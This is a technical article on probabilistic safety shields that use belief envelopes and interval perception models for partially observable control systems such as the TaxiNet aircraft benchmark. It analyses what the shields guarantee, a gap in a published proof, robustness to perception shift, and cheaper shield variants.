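The last row sums to −0.0005, so the shield blocks the action. With β = 0.84, the sum would be +0.0004 and the shield would allow the action, which agrees with the lowest probability of 0.844 found earlier.

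This backward calculation has precedents. *Epistemic irrelevance in credal nets* (De Cooman, Hermans and colleagues, 2010) gives an exact algorithm for tree-shaped models, with running time linear in the number of nodes. Krak and colleagues use a similar backward pass for systems with uncertain transitions. They assume known output probabilities and leave uncertain ones to future work, because it is unclear which form of independence to assume. The step-varying reading settles this for the shield, since it lets each state's rate vary freely at every step. The calculation could also handle uncertain transition probabilities if step 3 took the smallest average they allow. *Robust Filtering Through Coherent Lower Previsions* (Benavoli, Zaffalon and Miranda, 2011) treats the general problem, with convex sets for the initial belief, the sensor and the dynamics.

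Scarbro and Mangal write that carrying an envelope forward scales much better than recomputing the exact shield from the whole history. That is plausible for the fixed reading, but probably wrong for short runs under the step-varying reading that their shield uses. If each action has about three possible next states, the backward pass takes around a thousand multiplications per action for TaxiNet after 20 steps, and around 31,000 for their largest benchmark, which has 344 states, after 30 steps. The envelope was impractical on that larger model, whereas the backward pass should take well under a millisecond. Neither they nor the other sources report timings for a whole-history check with interval perception. The measurements by Junges and colleagues are for known sensor error rates and unknown vehicle decisions.

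The values shrink with every output, and after a few hundred outputs with rates near 0.1 they become too small for ordinary floating-point numbers. The computer then rounds them all to zero, so the final average is zero and every action passes, even unsafe ones. Dividing all the values by the largest after each step prevents this without affecting the check, which uses only the sign of the result. A history that is impossible under the intervals also gives zero for every action, so the shield should check for that separately and stop if it happens.

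For long runs, a sliding window limits the computation. The shield stores the envelope from some steps ago and checks only the outputs since then, starting from the old envelope instead of the initial belief. This remains sound because the old envelope contains every belief that was possible at the time. The shield could, for example, replace the stored envelope every 50 steps, computing the new one from the old one with the same backward method. The template would then reduce accuracy only once every 50 steps instead of at every step.

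### Choosing β

The threshold β sets how much doubt the shield tolerates about whether an action is allowed. At β = 0.9, an admitted action may have up to a 10% probability of being forbidden, and this risk recurs at every step. At β = 1, the action must be allowed in every state that has nonzero probability under any belief in the envelope, which can rule out every action after an output with wide intervals.

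A high β can leave the agent stuck even when the belief is known exactly. Suppose a plane is in one of three states:

| State | Probability | Straight | Steer left | Steer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far right, nose right | 0.2 | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Centre, nose right | 0.6 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Centre, nose left | 0.2 | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Score | | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

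With β = 0.9 the shield allows no action, and no improvement to the envelope would change that. With β = 0.8 it allows two of the three actions. Scarbro and Mangal tried nine values of β between 0.50 and 0.95. In their TaxiNet runs with randomly drawn error rates, the envelope shield got stuck in 12% of runs at β = 0.85 and 26.5% at β = 0.95.

A builder can roughly estimate the trade-off from one set of simulated runs by recording the highest worst-case score among the actions at each step. For any β, the shield would get stuck at the steps where this score is below β. The estimate is rough because changing β would also change the plane's path, so the final β needs its own test runs.

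### When no action passes

In Scarbro and Mangal's experiments, when the shield blocks the controller's preferred action, it substitutes a random admissible one. The controller assigns a value to every action, so choosing the admissible action with the highest value would have been just as easy and would probably steer better. If no action is admissible, Scarbro and Mangal count the run as stuck, though a real machine would still have to do something.

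The best fallback is an action that is safe in every state. If the table allows braking in every state, braking's weights are all 1, its score is always 1, and the shield always has an action it can allow. This works only if the table is right. The table can reasonably allow braking for a slow plane on an empty taxiway, but not for one crossing an active runway. In the landing example from Junges and colleagues, the fallback is to abort the landing and go around.

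Stopping to take more pictures helps if the outputs clearly favour some states, as in the table of three methods above. But if the intervals for two states overlap, more pictures can lower the worst-case score, because the step-varying reading allows every new output to count against the allowed state. In the earlier example where all four positions had the same interval, a second output lowered the exact worst-case score from 0.333 to 0.200. A shield that waits for certainty could therefore wait forever, so it needs a limit on the number of extra pictures and a plan for what to do after reaching it.

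If the machine can't stop, the shield can choose the action with the highest worst-case score, since it has already computed this score for every action. The shield should record each step where this happens and alert an operator. An assessor should count these steps separately from those where an action passed the check.

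## What the guarantee promises

The shield checks one action at a time, but a builder also needs to know how likely a whole run is to stay safe. Scarbro and Mangal prove one theorem about a single admitted action, then use it in a second theorem to bound the chance of staying in the safe set C for H steps.

### A single admitted action

According to the per-action theorem, if the true perception model lies within the intervals, then the state-based shield would allow any admitted action with probability at least β, given the history so far. The proof has three steps:

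1. No update drops a belief that the intervals allow, so the envelope always contains the true belief, meaning the one computed from the true error rates.
2. The action's score under the true belief is the probability that the table allows the action in the agent's actual state.
3. The worst-case score is the smallest in the envelope, so the true score can't be lower. Every admitted action has a worst-case score of at least β, so its true score is also at least β.

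If β = 0.95 and many runs produced exactly the same history, the table would allow the action in at least 95% of them. The action might still be forbidden in any particular run.

The guarantee also requires the controller to choose its actions from the history alone. Suppose two actions each have a score of 0.95 but are forbidden in different states. A controller with extra information about the state could pick whichever action is forbidden, so its choices would be allowed only 90% of the time. The controller in Scarbro and Mangal's tests meets this condition because it uses only past outputs and actions. A controller may violate it by using the network's exact distance estimate when the shield receives only the band.

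### A whole run

The whole-run theorem assumes that the agent starts in C, that every action comes from the shield, and that an allowed action taken in C keeps the agent in C with probability at least γ. Then, with probability at least λ over the training data, the agent stays in C for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H.

To prove this, suppose that the intervals contain the true perception model and that the agent has not yet left C. The next action is allowed with probability at least β, and an allowed action keeps the agent in C with probability at least γ. The agent therefore stays in C for one step with probability at least βγ, and for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H. By the union bound over the intervals' error rates, they contain the true model with probability at least λ.

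The bound also covers runs that end early because the shield allows no action, if stopping keeps the agent in C. A stopped agent then survives each remaining step with probability 1, which is more than βγ.

### Two separate probabilities

The probability λ describes the collection of labelled pictures, which happens once. The probability (βγ)^H describes a run, where chance affects the starting state, the motion, the network's outputs and any random choices by the controller.

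Suppose λ = 0.95 and (βγ)^H = 0.358. If 100 teams each collected their own pictures and built their own shields, we would expect at least 95 of them to have correct intervals. Each of those shields would keep its agent in C with probability at least 0.358, but the theorem gives no bound for the other shields.

A builder has only one of these shields and can't tell whether its intervals are correct. If they are wrong, they are wrong for every aircraft that uses them, so the error doesn't average out over many flights. The product of 0.95 and 0.358, about 0.34, applies only to a run for which someone has just collected a fresh dataset. More pictures can raise λ or narrow the intervals, but they don't change the 0.358, which depends only on β, γ and H.

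### A gap in the proof

The per-action theorem gives the probability that an action is allowed given the history. The whole-run proof must also condition on the agent not having left C so far. Scarbro and Mangal use the same lower bound for both probabilities, but the extra condition can lower the probability.

For example, suppose that C contains two states, A and B, and that the network always gives the same output, so the shield learns nothing from it. The action "go" has these effects:

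- From A, the agent stays in A with probability 8/9 and moves to B with probability 1/9.
- From B, it leaves C.
- From outside C, it returns to A.

With γ = 1, the formula for the table allows "go" in A and outside C, since "go" is certain to lead into C in both cases. It forbids "go" in B.

| | In A | In B | Outside C | Score of "go" | Never left C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
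| After one step | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| After two steps | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

A shield with β = 0.9 admits "go" both times. According to the theorem, the probability of staying in C for two steps is at least 0.9² = 0.81, but the true probability is 0.80. The score of 0.90 at the second step includes agents that have already left C. Among agents still in C, the action is allowed with probability only 0.80/0.90 = 0.89.

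The proof works if leaving C is permanent and the table allows no action outside C. If an action is allowed, the agent must then be in C and can never have left it. This means that

P(allowed | history) = P(allowed | history, never left) × P(never left | history).

The left-hand side is at least β and the last factor is at most 1, so the probability needed for the proof is also at least β.

For TaxiNet, both conditions hold if C contains all 15 non-failure states. Leaving C then means entering the failure state, which has no way out and no allowed actions. In other systems an agent may be able to return to C, as when a car that has drifted out of its lane steers back.

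A builder can repair the proof for such systems by changing the update. After the prediction step, the shield sets the probability of every state outside C to zero, then weights and normalises as usual. The resulting beliefs describe an agent that has never left C, which is what the proof requires. *Approximate Safety Verification and Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2014) uses a similar belief that counts only paths inside the safe set. In the example, "go" would score 0.89 at the second step, and the shield would block it. Because these beliefs always place the agent in C, the shield needs a separate alarm for evidence that the agent has left.

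### A bound that needs neither condition

A weaker bound holds even without the repair. Suppose that the action at some step is allowed with probability p, which is at least β. The agent can leave C at that step if the action is forbidden, which has probability 1 − p, or if the action is allowed but has an unlucky outcome, which has probability at most p(1 − γ). The total is at most 1 − pγ, and therefore at most 1 − βγ. Adding this up over H steps gives a probability of staying in C of at least

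1 − H(1 − βγ).

In the two-state example, the bound is 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.80, which equals the true probability, so no better bound holds in general.

### What the numbers certify

The table compares the two bounds for γ = 1, the value in all four of Scarbro and Mangal's benchmarks.

| β | Product bound, 20 steps | Union bound, 20 steps | Product bound, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.122 | none | 0.00003 |
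| 0.95 | 0.358 | 0 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.818 | 0.80 | 0.366 |
| 0.9975 | 0.951 | 0.95 | 0.779 |
| 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.98 | 0.905 |

At β = 0.95, the product bound guarantees only a 0.358 probability of staying safe over 20 steps, and the union bound guarantees nothing. To guarantee 0.95 over 20 steps, β must be at least 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.9974, under the product bound and 0.9975 under the union bound. The gap in the proof therefore makes little difference at thresholds this high, but it makes a large one at the thresholds tested, which go no higher than 0.95.

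A threshold of 0.9974 is very demanding for a network like TaxiNet's, because the odds that the action is allowed must be about 390 to 1. Given the network's measured error rates, each "centred" output multiplies the odds of the centre band over the far-right band by only 3.5. Starting from even odds, the shield would need five of these outputs in a row while the plane stays in its band, even if it knew the error rates exactly. Shields with such a high threshold would probably get stuck in most runs.

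A γ below 1 lowers the certificate further, and no choice of β can make up for it. In the taxiing model of Scarbro and colleagues, each command has a 5% chance of being carried out as each of the other two. A plane in the far-left band with its nose to the left leaves the taxiway if it goes straight or steers left, so even the command to steer right has a 10% chance of failure. If C includes this state, γ can't exceed 0.9.

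Choosing a smaller C doesn't help. If C contains any state where the nose points left, then going straight or steering left from the one furthest to the left takes the plane out of C, which again limits γ to 0.9. The same argument works for a nose pointing right. If C contains only states where the nose points straight ahead, every command has at least a 10% chance of turning the plane out of C. The certificate over 20 steps therefore can't exceed 0.9²⁰ = 0.12, even with perfect perception. The benchmarks reach γ = 1 because their tables allow only actions whose possible outcomes are all safe.

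### Why a sound shield can fail often

Soundness means the shield never admits an action whose true score is below β. It doesn't limit how often the controller takes the remaining risk. Suppose a machine can advance or wait, and at every step there is a 5% chance of an obstacle ahead that its camera can't detect. Advancing into an obstacle is a failure, while waiting is always safe. Advancing has a score of 0.95, so a shield with β = 0.95 admits it every time. A controller rewarded for progress will keep advancing, and over 20 steps it fails with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Risk builds up as it does when the state is visible, and the example reaches the product bound exactly.

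The theorems therefore describe different kinds of safety. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026, *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*) distinguish guarantees at each point in time from guarantees over a finite horizon. Earlier belief-based filters gave only the first kind, so they develop a safety filter that gives the second. Gao and colleagues also define their invariant sets by whether the whole path stays inside, and contrast this with definitions based on each moment separately.

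The belief envelope tracks where the agent might be, but not how much risk it has already taken. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* has the same limitation, which its designers accept to keep the computation manageable. Heck and colleagues propose an "optimistic" shield that adds up past risk and allows only the safest actions once the total is too high. But it assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in every outcome that chance could have produced but didn't, so it doesn't guarantee that overall risk stays within the limit.

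A builder can get a full guarantee from the union bound by giving each run a risk budget. Let p be the worst-case score of the agent's action. At each step, the shield subtracts 1 − pγ from the budget, and it allows only actions for which this amount is no more than what remains. If the budget is 0.05, the total risk along every possible history is at most 0.05, and so is the average over histories. The agent then stays in C with probability at least 0.95, if the intervals are correct and stopping is safe. With γ = 1, actions that are allowed in every possible state use none of the budget, which leaves it for the few steps that need it. In the obstacle example, though, the machine could advance only once.

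If, as before, leaving C is permanent and no action is allowed outside it, the per-action theorem does limit the probability that the agent has already left C when the shield admits an action. An admitted action is allowed with probability at least β, and it can be allowed only if the agent is still in C, so the probability that the agent has left is at most 1 − β, however long the run has lasted. The agent may leave C in many runs, but in most of them the outputs must then make the shield block every action.

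### Getting stuck, stopping and longer runs

Neither theorem guarantees progress, since a shield that blocks every action from the start satisfies both. Scarbro and colleagues show that even with perfect perception, the chance of getting stuck can be arbitrarily close to 1. For example, suppose the limit on risk is 10% and every action in some state has a risk of 10.1%, so the shield allows none of them. An earlier action that leads to this state with probability 0.99, and otherwise to a completely safe one, has a risk of just under 10%, so the shield allows it and the agent then gets stuck 99% of the time.

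If a stuck agent falls back on the least bad action instead of stopping safely, the whole-run bound no longer applies.

The guarantee also weakens with every step. The shield doesn't use H, so a builder can calculate a certificate for any length of run, but at β = 0.95 and γ = 1 the certificate falls below 1% after 90 steps. The certificate also depends on how often the shield acts. Dividing the same run into 40 steps instead of 20 lowers the certificate at β = 0.95 from 0.358 to 0.13. To keep it at 0.358, the builder would have to raise β to about 0.975.

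### From a continuous taxiway to a finite model

Both theorems apply to the finite model, where every position in a band behaves the same way. This isn't true on a real taxiway. In the TaxiNet model, a plane in the far-left band that points straight ahead stays in its band if it goes straight. But "straight ahead" covers headings up to about 12 degrees to either side, and the band ends at 8 metres. A plane at 7.9 metres, pointing 11 degrees outwards, leaves the taxiway after rolling about half a metre. The model's probability of staying safe by going straight is 1, when the true probability from that position is 0.

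*Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) identifies the same problem. If transition probabilities vary a lot within a grid cell, the real system may not be as safe as the grid computation indicates. Under suitable smoothness assumptions, the difference has an upper bound. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), a survey, gives one such bound as the product of the number of steps, the cell size, the volume of the state space, and a Lipschitz constant, which measures how quickly the distribution of the next state changes as the current state changes.

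This limit is often too large to be useful. Suppose we rescale position and heading to run from 0 to 1, so the volume is 1, and the Lipschitz constant is also 1. With 20 steps and cells 0.2 wide, the limit is 20 × 0.2 = 4, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Bringing it down to 0.05 requires cells 0.0025 wide, or 400 × 400 = 160,000 cells, far more than the 344 states at which the envelope was already impractical. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) notes that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The formula also requires the next state to have a smooth probability density, which a plane that moves without randomness doesn't have.

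Scarbro and Mangal suggest lowering γ to account for this error, but leave the details to future work. An error of 0.0025 per step would reduce γ from 1 to 0.9975, and the certificate over 20 steps could then be at most 0.951. The calculation would also have to allow for hidden states. *Approximate Safety Verification and Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Hybrid Systems* proves an error bound for hidden states that shrinks to zero as the grid gets finer, but it assumes a known perception model instead of intervals.

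## When the perception model is wrong

The shield is sound only relative to its perception model. The proofs require the true belief to lie inside the envelope, which assumes that the true error rates lie within the intervals, the chance of an error depends only on the current state, the controller knows no more about the state than the shield does, and the transition probabilities are exact. Scarbro and Mangal did not test the shield with any of these assumptions violated. In both test settings, the simulator used a table of error rates from inside the intervals and drew each output independently, and the controller saw only the last ten outputs and actions.

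### Error rates outside the intervals

Scarbro and Mangal use "deployment shift" to mean a change in the error rates, which fog or a scratched lens might cause. They also use it for the sampling error of a finite dataset. The intervals cover sampling error but not the effects of fog, because their width depends on the number of pictures and not on how much conditions vary.

More data can make a shift more dangerous because it narrows the interval for the error rate. With 151 "centred" outputs in 629 far-right pictures, that interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.31. Ten times as many pictures with the same proportion would narrow it to about 0.22 to 0.26. If a low sun then raised the true rate to 0.28, the rate would fall outside the narrower interval, though the original one would still contain it.

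The two-state example shows what happens next. The shield assumes that state 2 produces the output o at most 40% of the time, and it computes a lowest probability of 0.538 for state 1. Suppose the true rate in state 2 is 60%. The probability of state 1 can then be as low as

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.4375.

With β = 0.5, the shield permits an action that is allowed only in state 1, even though the action's true score is below the threshold. Repeated outputs widen the gap between the shield's lowest probability for state 1 and the true probability. After three o outputs in a row, the shield's lowest probability is 0.78, while the true probability can be 0.51.

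The shield gives the operator no warning. Its linear programs still have solutions, because Clopper–Pearson upper bounds are never zero and so the model never rules out an output. Seeing o at the first step isn't unusual either, since its true probability in this case is 0.64 and the shield's model allows anything between 0.40 and 0.70. If the plane stayed in state 2 for a long time, the outputs would eventually reveal the problem, because a rate of 60% fits neither state 1 (70% to 90%) nor state 2 (20% to 40%). But the shield doesn't test how well its model fits the history, so a builder would have to add that test.

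The size of a realistic shift depends on the network. Peper and colleagues show four pictures of their simulated car at the same position on a track 1.8 units long, with increasing image noise. The network misjudged the position by 0.01 without noise, 0.25 at the noise level used to build the model, and 0.46 and 0.58 at higher levels. These are single pictures, but they suggest that a moderate change in image quality can move an error rate well outside an interval.

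The network's own confidence may not reliably show when the perception model is wrong. Scarbro and Mangal cite a 2019 study by Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues, which found that such uncertainty estimates can get worse when the data shift. A better check is to compare the network's outputs with the true state at places where it is known, such as a surveyed holding point.

### Errors that come in runs

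An error rate can be correct on average and still mislead the shield. Suppose a camera misses an obstacle in 1% of pictures in clear light and in 41% in glare, and there is glare a tenth of the time. The average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 5%. If the light stays the same for three pictures, the probability of missing the obstacle in all three is

0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.41³ = 0.0069.

Three misses in a row are about 55 times more likely than they would be if errors were independent at the pooled rate of 5%, which would give a probability of 0.05³ = 0.000125.

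Suppose also that the camera outputs "empty" 95% of the time when the road is empty, in any light, and that an obstacle and an empty road are equally likely at first. After three "empty" outputs, the pooled rate gives a probability of 0.9999 that the road is empty, but the true probability is 0.992. A shield with β = 0.9975, roughly the value needed to certify 95% safety over 20 steps, would let the vehicle drive on when it shouldn't. Even an interval that reached 12% would give 0.998, which is still above β.

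This is different from the step-to-step variation that the envelope covers. The envelope contains the true belief as long as the probability of each output, given the current state and all earlier actions and outputs, stays within its interval. The weighted products then stay between the same bounds as before, if the light doesn't affect how the vehicle moves. In the example, the first miss has a probability of 5%, the second 34% and the third 41%, because each miss makes glare more likely. An interval from 1% to 41% would cover every possible sequence of light and glare, but an interval around 5% would fail at the second miss.

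Clustered errors are easy to find in labelled runs, but only if the builder keeps the pictures in order. Here the perception model would miss the obstacle in two consecutive pictures 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.25% if its errors were independent. TaxiNet probably has this problem, because Fremont and colleagues traced some of its failures to shadows, which last for many frames.

### A controller that sees more than the shield

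Reinforcement-learning agents often take the raw camera image as input, which violates the per-action theorem's condition that the controller chooses from the history alone. The guarantee can then fail completely. Suppose states A and B are equally likely, and the table allows steering left only in A and right only in B. A shield with β = 0.5 admits both actions, but a controller that can tell the states apart could steer right in A and left in B, taking an action the table forbids every time.

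A controller could learn this pattern without being hostile, for example if it earns reward for speed and the forbidden action happens to be the faster one in each state. The extra information might equally make the controller safer, but the theorem doesn't cover either case.

A weaker guarantee still holds for a single decision. If the shield admits m actions, the controller picks a forbidden one with probability at most m(1 − β), because each admitted action is forbidden with probability at most 1 − β. With TaxiNet's three actions and β = 0.95, the bound is 15% instead of 5%.

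The correction doesn't carry over to a whole run, because the controller's actions become evidence about the state. If the controller steers left only in B, then a command to steer left means the plane is in B. The belief update doesn't use this evidence, so it still assigns A and B equal probability.

Simulation can reveal the problem because the true state is available. Over many runs, the share of admitted actions that the table forbids should be at most 1 minus the average worst-case score of all admitted actions. If it is clearly higher, the controller may be using information that the shield lacks, or another assumption has failed. The simplest remedy is to give the controller the same perception outputs as the shield, as Scarbro and Mangal did, though this may reduce performance.

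### Deliberate manipulation

Confidence intervals estimate how often errors occur when pictures arise in the same way as the training data, so they do not account for someone tampering with the camera or the scene. An attacker chooses the picture, so an error that occurred once in a thousand training pictures can occur every time. If an output never appeared in 300 pictures, the upper bound on its rate is 0.030, but an attacker who can produce that output at will can raise the rate to 1.

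Letting the rates vary from step to step doesn't help, because they must still stay within the intervals. More data doesn't help either, because the data describe the wrong process. An attacker who knows the shield can also choose outputs that look normal and keep the evidence plausible, or alternate between conflicting outputs until the shield gets stuck.

If an attacker might control the output completely, the only safe interval for every rate is 0 to 1. The outputs then give no information, and the shield can rely only on the starting belief and the known motion. If a builder could justify a limit p on the probability of manipulation at each step, whatever happened before, each interval would instead run from (1 − p)Z⁻ to (1 − p)Z⁺ + p. The builder would have to get p from an assessment of who can reach the sensor, or from a second sensor that is hard to attack in the same way, because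 labelled pictures can't provide it.

### Unknown dynamics

The shield uses the transition probabilities twice, in the state-based table and in the prediction step. If a wet surface makes the plane drift further than the model assumes, the shield may allow the wrong actions and predict the wrong position for the plane. Several shields from 2026 learn these probabilities from data, but they assume the agent can see the state.

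Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put Clopper–Pearson intervals around the transition probabilities. Their shield tracks a violation budget, which is the probability of breaking the safety rule that the agent is still allowed. With each action, the agent also divides the remaining budget among the possible next states. The shield accepts the choice only if the expected budget at the next step is no more than the current one, even under the worst transition probabilities in the intervals.

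This division avoids the difficulty in Heck and colleagues' left-or-right example, where a policy may do harm on one side but not on both. The agent must assign the whole budget to one side in advance, so the shield can allow harm there and block it on the other.

If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that obeys the shield meets the required safety probability over the whole run. Under further conditions, the shielded agent also earns almost as much reward as the best policy that is safe under every model in the intervals. The method needs samples of every action in every state. The builder must also know which transitions are possible, or a minimum probability for those that are, since no number of samples can prove that a transition never happens.

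Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action in their experiments. A shield built from plain estimates often missed the safety target at small and moderate sample sizes, while the robust shields met it. But in one version of Pac-Man, small samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the target. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, so the theorem is better evidence than the measurements.

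*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* builds a shield from a fixed dataset collected by an earlier policy. It assumes that the builder knows which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. The method uses the data to put an interval around each transition probability, and the shield assumes the worst case within these intervals. With high probability over the dataset, they contain the true dynamics. But the shield checks only the risk from the current state onwards and ignores risk already taken. The intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality, which is simple but loose for rare events. For an event that never occurred in 300 samples, with an error probability of 0.0002 per interval, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of about 0.12, while Clopper–Pearson gives 0.030.

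Neither shield covers perception errors, but a builder could add transition intervals to the belief envelope. Let f(s, s′) be the probability that the plane was in s and moved to s′. It must lie between b(s) times the lower transition bound and b(s) times the upper one, and its sum over s′ must equal b(s). These conditions are linear, so the update remains a linear program. The state-based table would also have to use the worst-case transition probabilities. If each of the two sets of intervals holds with 95% confidence, both hold together with at least 90% confidence, because their error probabilities add up to at most 10%.

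### Checking the model on new data

Before a system moves to a new airport or season, someone can collect labelled pictures from the new setting and test whether the old intervals still fit. Peper and colleagues use a Bayesian test. For each state, they start with a uniform distribution over all possible sets of output probabilities, update it with the new counts, and draw many samples from the result. The share of samples inside the old intervals is the state's conformance score, the probability that those intervals still hold for that state in the new setting.

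In the two-state example, this would catch the error quickly. If six of ten new pictures from state 2 produced o, the probability that the true rate lay between 0.2 and 0.4 would be about 10%. With 60 of 100, it would be below 0.01%.

Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that has to come within 2 units of a target while its estimate of the target's position is noisy. In four test sets without any shift, the scores were between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten test sets with a constant offset in the estimate, every score was 0.0000. The scores separated the two groups perfectly, but the smallest offset was 2.45 units, more than the radius of the target area, and at that offset the agent's success rate had already fallen from 100% to about 50%. Peper and colleagues left out smaller offsets, where an assessor would most need the score, because they couldn't clearly label those cases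 as inside or outside the model.

Their way of combining the scores is also too lenient for a shield. They report the median over all states, because states with few pictures get unreliable scores. Six of TaxiNet's 15 non-failure states are in the outermost bands, where errors are most dangerous. Even if all six scored zero, the median would still be one of the other nine states' scores.

The shield's guarantee requires every interval to hold at once. The method treats the states separately, so the probability that the whole table fits is the product of their scores. If all 15 states scored 0.78, the best result without any shift, the product would be about 2%. An assessor should therefore check each state's score, starting with the states where a mistake could be fatal, and collect enough pictures there to make the score meaningful.

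The check happens before deployment and needs labelled data, so it can't detect fog that arrives halfway through a run.

### How much error a policy can tolerate

Sometimes nobody knows how far the error rates might move. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) instead compute how far they can move, δ, before a given policy loses too much of its expected total reward. As long as every output probability stays within δ of its assumed value, the loss stays within a limit that the designer chooses.

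A larger δ allows every perception model that a smaller one does, so the worst-case value cannot rise as δ grows. The algorithm can therefore find the largest acceptable δ by repeatedly halving the search interval. At each trial value, it finds the worst perception model within δ. The error rates can stay the same throughout, as in the fixed reading, or depend on the history, much as in the step-varying reading. The history-dependent version always gives an equal or smaller δ and is much easier to compute. On a small rover problem with a permitted loss of 10%, it gave a δ of 0.101, compared with 0.108 for the fixed version.

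The tolerance varies enormously between problems. This table gives results for the history-dependent version:

| Benchmark | δ for a 5% loss | δ for a 25% loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger: listen, then choose the door without a tiger | 0.0031 | 0.0149 |
| Baby: decide when to feed a baby that may be hungry | 0.0268 | 0.1405 |
| RockSample: a rover looks for valuable rocks on a 5 × 5 grid | 0.1413 | 0.7063 |

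Tiger's tolerance is so small that it is hard to check. Estimating an error rate near 15% to within 0.0031 with 95% confidence takes about 50,000 labelled samples, and even a slight shift would use up the tolerance. For the RockSample policy, a few hundred samples would be enough.

The analysis can also help choose between policies. Kraske and colleagues compared two policies for inspecting parts, one designed for a machine that is right 99% of the time and one for a machine that is right about 90% of the time. Each accepted about 1 in 100 faulty parts on the machine it was designed for, but the policy for the less accurate machine tolerated much more additional error. That policy can reach the 1-in-100 rate only by measuring parts more than once, so its advantage would shrink if repeated measurements of the same part tended to be wrong together.

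The method assumes that the transition probabilities are known and that any output assigned zero probability in a state cannot occur there. It also needs a policy with a manageable number of memory states. The controller in Scarbro and Mangal's tests stores ten pairs of outputs and actions, which for TaxiNet could mean 48¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, memory states. A simple fallback policy would be a more realistic candidate.

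A builder can do a smaller version of the calculation for a single decision. In the two-state example with β = 0.5, the action's lowest score stays at or above the threshold until the rate of o in state 2 reaches 0.467. The interval ends at 0.4, so the rate can exceed it by 0.067 before the score falls below the threshold. Logging this margin would show which decisions depend most on the error rates being right.

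### Separate and wider intervals

When the builder knows what causes a shift, the best remedy is usually to measure the error rates separately for each condition. The glare example shows how much the treatment of the light matters after three "empty" outputs, taking the rates in each condition as known:

| Treatment of the light | Lowest probability that the road is empty |
|---|---|
| One pooled rate of 5% | 0.9999 |
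| One interval from 1% to 41% | 0.926 |
| Light included in the hidden state | 0.992 |
| Light measured: clear | 0.999999 |
| Light measured: glare | 0.926 |

A light sensor gives the most useful result. With β = 0.9975, the vehicle has to wait for only two "empty" outputs in clear light, but eight in glare. Without a sensor, the shield can treat "clear" and "glare" as part of the hidden state and infer the light from the outputs. This doubles the number of non-failure states, and the builder has to model how often the light changes. The single wide interval needs neither a sensor nor a model of the light, but it makes the vehicle as cautious in clear light as in glare.

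All three remedies need labelled pictures from each condition, and they protect only against conditions that the builder thought of. For other conditions, the builder can widen every interval by a safety margin. Adding the margin directly is better than lowering the error rate α, because the extra width from a lower α shrinks as the dataset grows.

If the builder had added a margin by raising the upper bound for state 2 from 0.4 to 0.6, the shield would have computed the correct worst case of 0.4375 and blocked the action. But the outputs would then give much less information about the state. Starting from the same envelope, it takes five o outputs in a row to bring the lowest probability of state 1 above 0.9 with the original intervals, and seventeen with the wider interval.

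## Simpler and cheaper shields

Scarbro and Mangal's belief envelope takes 83 milliseconds per decision on average on TaxiNet and was too slow for two of their four benchmarks. Simpler shields run faster because they keep less information about where the agent might be. Some need no error rates, but each simpler shield has a weaker guarantee than the envelope or depends on a stronger assumption.

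### Using only the latest output

The current-observation shield uses only the network's latest output. It starts from a uniform prior, which treats all states as equally likely, then weights each state by the estimated rate at which the network produces that output in that state, and normalises. It allows an action if the admissibility score under this belief is at least β. The same output always gives the same belief, so a builder can compute every decision in advance. For TaxiNet, the shield is a table of 16 outputs by three actions.

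Suppose the nose is known to point right and the network outputs "centred". With the measured rates of 0.842, 0.339 and 0.240 for the three bands, going straight has a score of (0.842 + 0.339)/1.421 = 0.83, so a shield with β = 0.8 allows it. If the plane's history makes the far-right band ten times as likely as either of the others, the true score is 0.33, but the shield still allows the action.

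The score is correct only if the states are equally likely before the output arrives and the estimated rates are exact. A controller that steers towards the centreline breaks the first condition by design. Waiting for another output doesn't help, because a second "centred" output produces the same belief as the first.

When the shield ignores history, its belief doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so errors in the motion model can't build up in the belief, and one misleading output affects only one decision. This shield is a reasonable choice when each output almost identifies the state.

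### Tracking a single belief

The single-belief shield runs the ordinary belief update and treats the estimated error rates as exact. On TaxiNet it takes 9.4 microseconds per decision, almost 9,000 times faster than the envelope.

If the estimates were exact, the shield would compute the true score and avoid the accuracy loss caused by the envelope's template. Estimates from a finite dataset are almost never exact, and their errors compound. Suppose the plane is equally likely to be in the centre or far-right band, stays where it is, and the network outputs "centred" five times. The estimated rates of 0.842 and 0.240 give odds of 531 to 1 for the centre band. If the true far-right rate is 0.308, the upper end of its interval, the odds are only 153 to 1. A shield with β = 0.9974 needs odds of about 390 to 1, so using the estimated rates, it would wrongly admit an action that is allowed only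 in the centre band.

For the same history and β, the single-belief shield admits every action the envelope shield admits. The estimated rates lie inside the intervals, so the single belief lies inside the envelope, and an action's score under that belief can't be below its worst-case score. The single-belief shield therefore blocks less, but the extra actions it admits might fail the test under other plausible rates.

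A builder should also remove zeros from the estimated table. A zero lets a single output rule out the true state, and if every state the plane could be in has a zero for that output, the update divides by zero. A simple fix is to add one imaginary picture to every count. With 300 pictures and 16 outputs, this changes a rate of zero to 1/316, or about 0.003.

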